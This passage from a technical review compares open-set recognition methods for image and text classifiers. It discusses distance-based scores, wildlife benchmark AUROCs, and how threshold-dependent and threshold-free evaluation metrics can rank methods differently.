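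A softmax over ordinary distances depends only on the differences between them, a problem that inverse distances avoid. With two classes and inverse distances, an input at distances 0.5 and 1 from the class means gets probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At distances of 50 and 50.5, both probabilities are practically 0.5, so the second factor in the score is almost zero. The classifier therefore rejects inputs far from every class mean, however large their logits are, which makes its acceptance region bounded.

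A drawback is that the score depends on the scale of the features. If every distance in the first example were ten times as large, the probabilities would be 0.52 and 0.48, even though the classes would be no closer together relative to their size.

Huo and colleagues tested the method on 10 groups of African animals and 18 groups of Swedish ones. In both tests, the unknowns were mostly African species such as zebras, giraffes and baboons. The table gives the AUROCs:

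| Method | African animals | Swedish animals |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.1 | 91.2 |
| OpenMax | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| Class means and logits combined | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| NNGuide | 92.9 | 97.8 |
| PostMax | 94.2 | 80.6 |

The combined method gained 0.3 points over MSP on the African animals and 4.1 on the Swedish ones. NNGuide was slightly worse than MSP on the African animals and 6.6 points better on the Swedish ones. Huo and colleagues point out that the unknown images came from the same source as the African training images, which made them harder to distinguish from those images. The results fit the pattern that distances help more with far unknowns.

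PostMax, which adjusts the logits by the length of the feature vector, is an exception to the pattern. It was the best method on the African animals but far behind MSP on the Swedish ones, so using information from feature space doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Huo and colleagues don't report results for the class-mean distances alone, so it's unclear whether the gain over MSP comes from combining the distances with the logits or whether the distances would have done just as well by themselves. They give the Swedish result as 95.08 in the text and 95.35 in the table, but either figure supports the same conclusion.

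### What each measure tests

The text comparisons mainly use macro F1 and accuracy, which depend on the threshold, while most of the image comparisons use AUROC, which doesn't. This makes the two sets of results less contradictory than they look. MSP could rank known messages above unknown ones well and still get a poor macro F1 with a threshold of 0.5. The high AUROC of the retrained image classifiers doesn't show that known images alone are enough to set a good threshold for them.

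Even measures that don't depend on a threshold can rank the scores differently. In the 100-epoch network on TinyImageNet, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than MSP (69.6 vs. 68.9) but a lower OSCR (50.7 vs. 51.4). OSCR also requires known images to be classified correctly, and a low softmax probability often indicates a mistake between two known classes. A developer who cares about those mistakes might prefer MSP, even though it detects unknown images slightly less well.

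Methods with similar AUROCs can also have very different error rates at a particular threshold. On the African animals, NNGuide had an AUROC of 92.9 and ViM, which combines logits with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data, had 93.5. When Huo and colleagues set the threshold to be right for 95% of one group of images, the error rate on the other group was 28.7% for NNGuide and 14.4% for ViM. These differences don't always change which method does best. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier switched to a similar measure, the method that had originally done best was still among the best in 83% of cases.

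The proportion of unknowns in a test set affects some threshold-free measures. In the wildlife tests, about 77% of the African images were unknown, compared with about 42% of the Swedish ones. For MSP, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting unknowns was 96.6 on the African test and 83.6 on the Swedish one, although its AUROC was only two points lower on the Swedish test. Precision falls when unknowns are rarer, even if the classifier ranks images just as well.

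Miller and colleagues also compared methods at fixed rates of false acceptance. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used some CIFAR-100 classes as unknowns. With the threshold set to accept 10% of the unknown images, CAC correctly labelled 73.8% of the known images and softmax 51.4%. With it set to accept 1%, the figures were 32.5% and 23.4%. These figures are closer to what a developer needs than an AUROC is. However, Miller and colleagues took the softmax results from an earlier paper, so the training differed. Choosing such a threshold also requires examples of the unknown classes.

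Few studies set both thresholds in the same way using only known inputs. Siwek and colleagues did so in their electronic nose experiment, where the distance score accepted far fewer unknown readings than the logit score. Distance had a much larger advantage there than in most of the image comparisons, but the network was small and the readings may not have been independent.
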